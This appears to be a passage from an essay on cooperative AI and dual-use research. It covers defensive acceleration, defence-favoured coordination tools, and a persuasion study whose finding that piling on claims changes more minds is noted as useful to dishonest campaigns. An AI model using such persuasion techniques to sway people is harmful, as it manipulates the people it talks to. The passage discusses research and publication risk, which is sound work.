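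Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. He prefers decentralised ones that don't put a single authority in charge. Private computation fits this standard well, unlike a chip that its maker can switch off remotely. But attack and defence are hard to separate in a smart contract, because it can protect a buyer's deposit from a dishonest go-between and also enforce a threat against the buyer.

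Forethought doesn't divide the field into structural and social tools, and some of its proposals for defence-favoured coordination need a lot of social skill. It relies on careful design to separate good versions from bad ones, and has said it isn't yet confident which are best. This is more flexible than a ban on social skills, but it gives funders less guidance. A rule favouring tools that don't need to read people is cruder but easier to apply, and it would rightly send most extra money to verification.

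Another view in cooperative AI is that developers are producing these social skills anyway, so the field should study them without advancing them. Hackenburg and colleagues' work shows why such study is worthwhile, since it revealed that slowing the AI down removed its advantage. But its finding that more claims persuade more people is just as useful to a dishonest campaign, which shows how hard it is to study these skills without advancing them.

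The Cooperative AI Foundation advises researchers to consider the risks each time they choose a project or decide whether to publish, since they often can't undo either decision. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and the measurements needed to check their results. They withheld all but 24 example conversations, in line with UK AI Security Institute policy. One reason was that developers could train more persuasive models on transcripts labelled with how far each one changed someone's mind.
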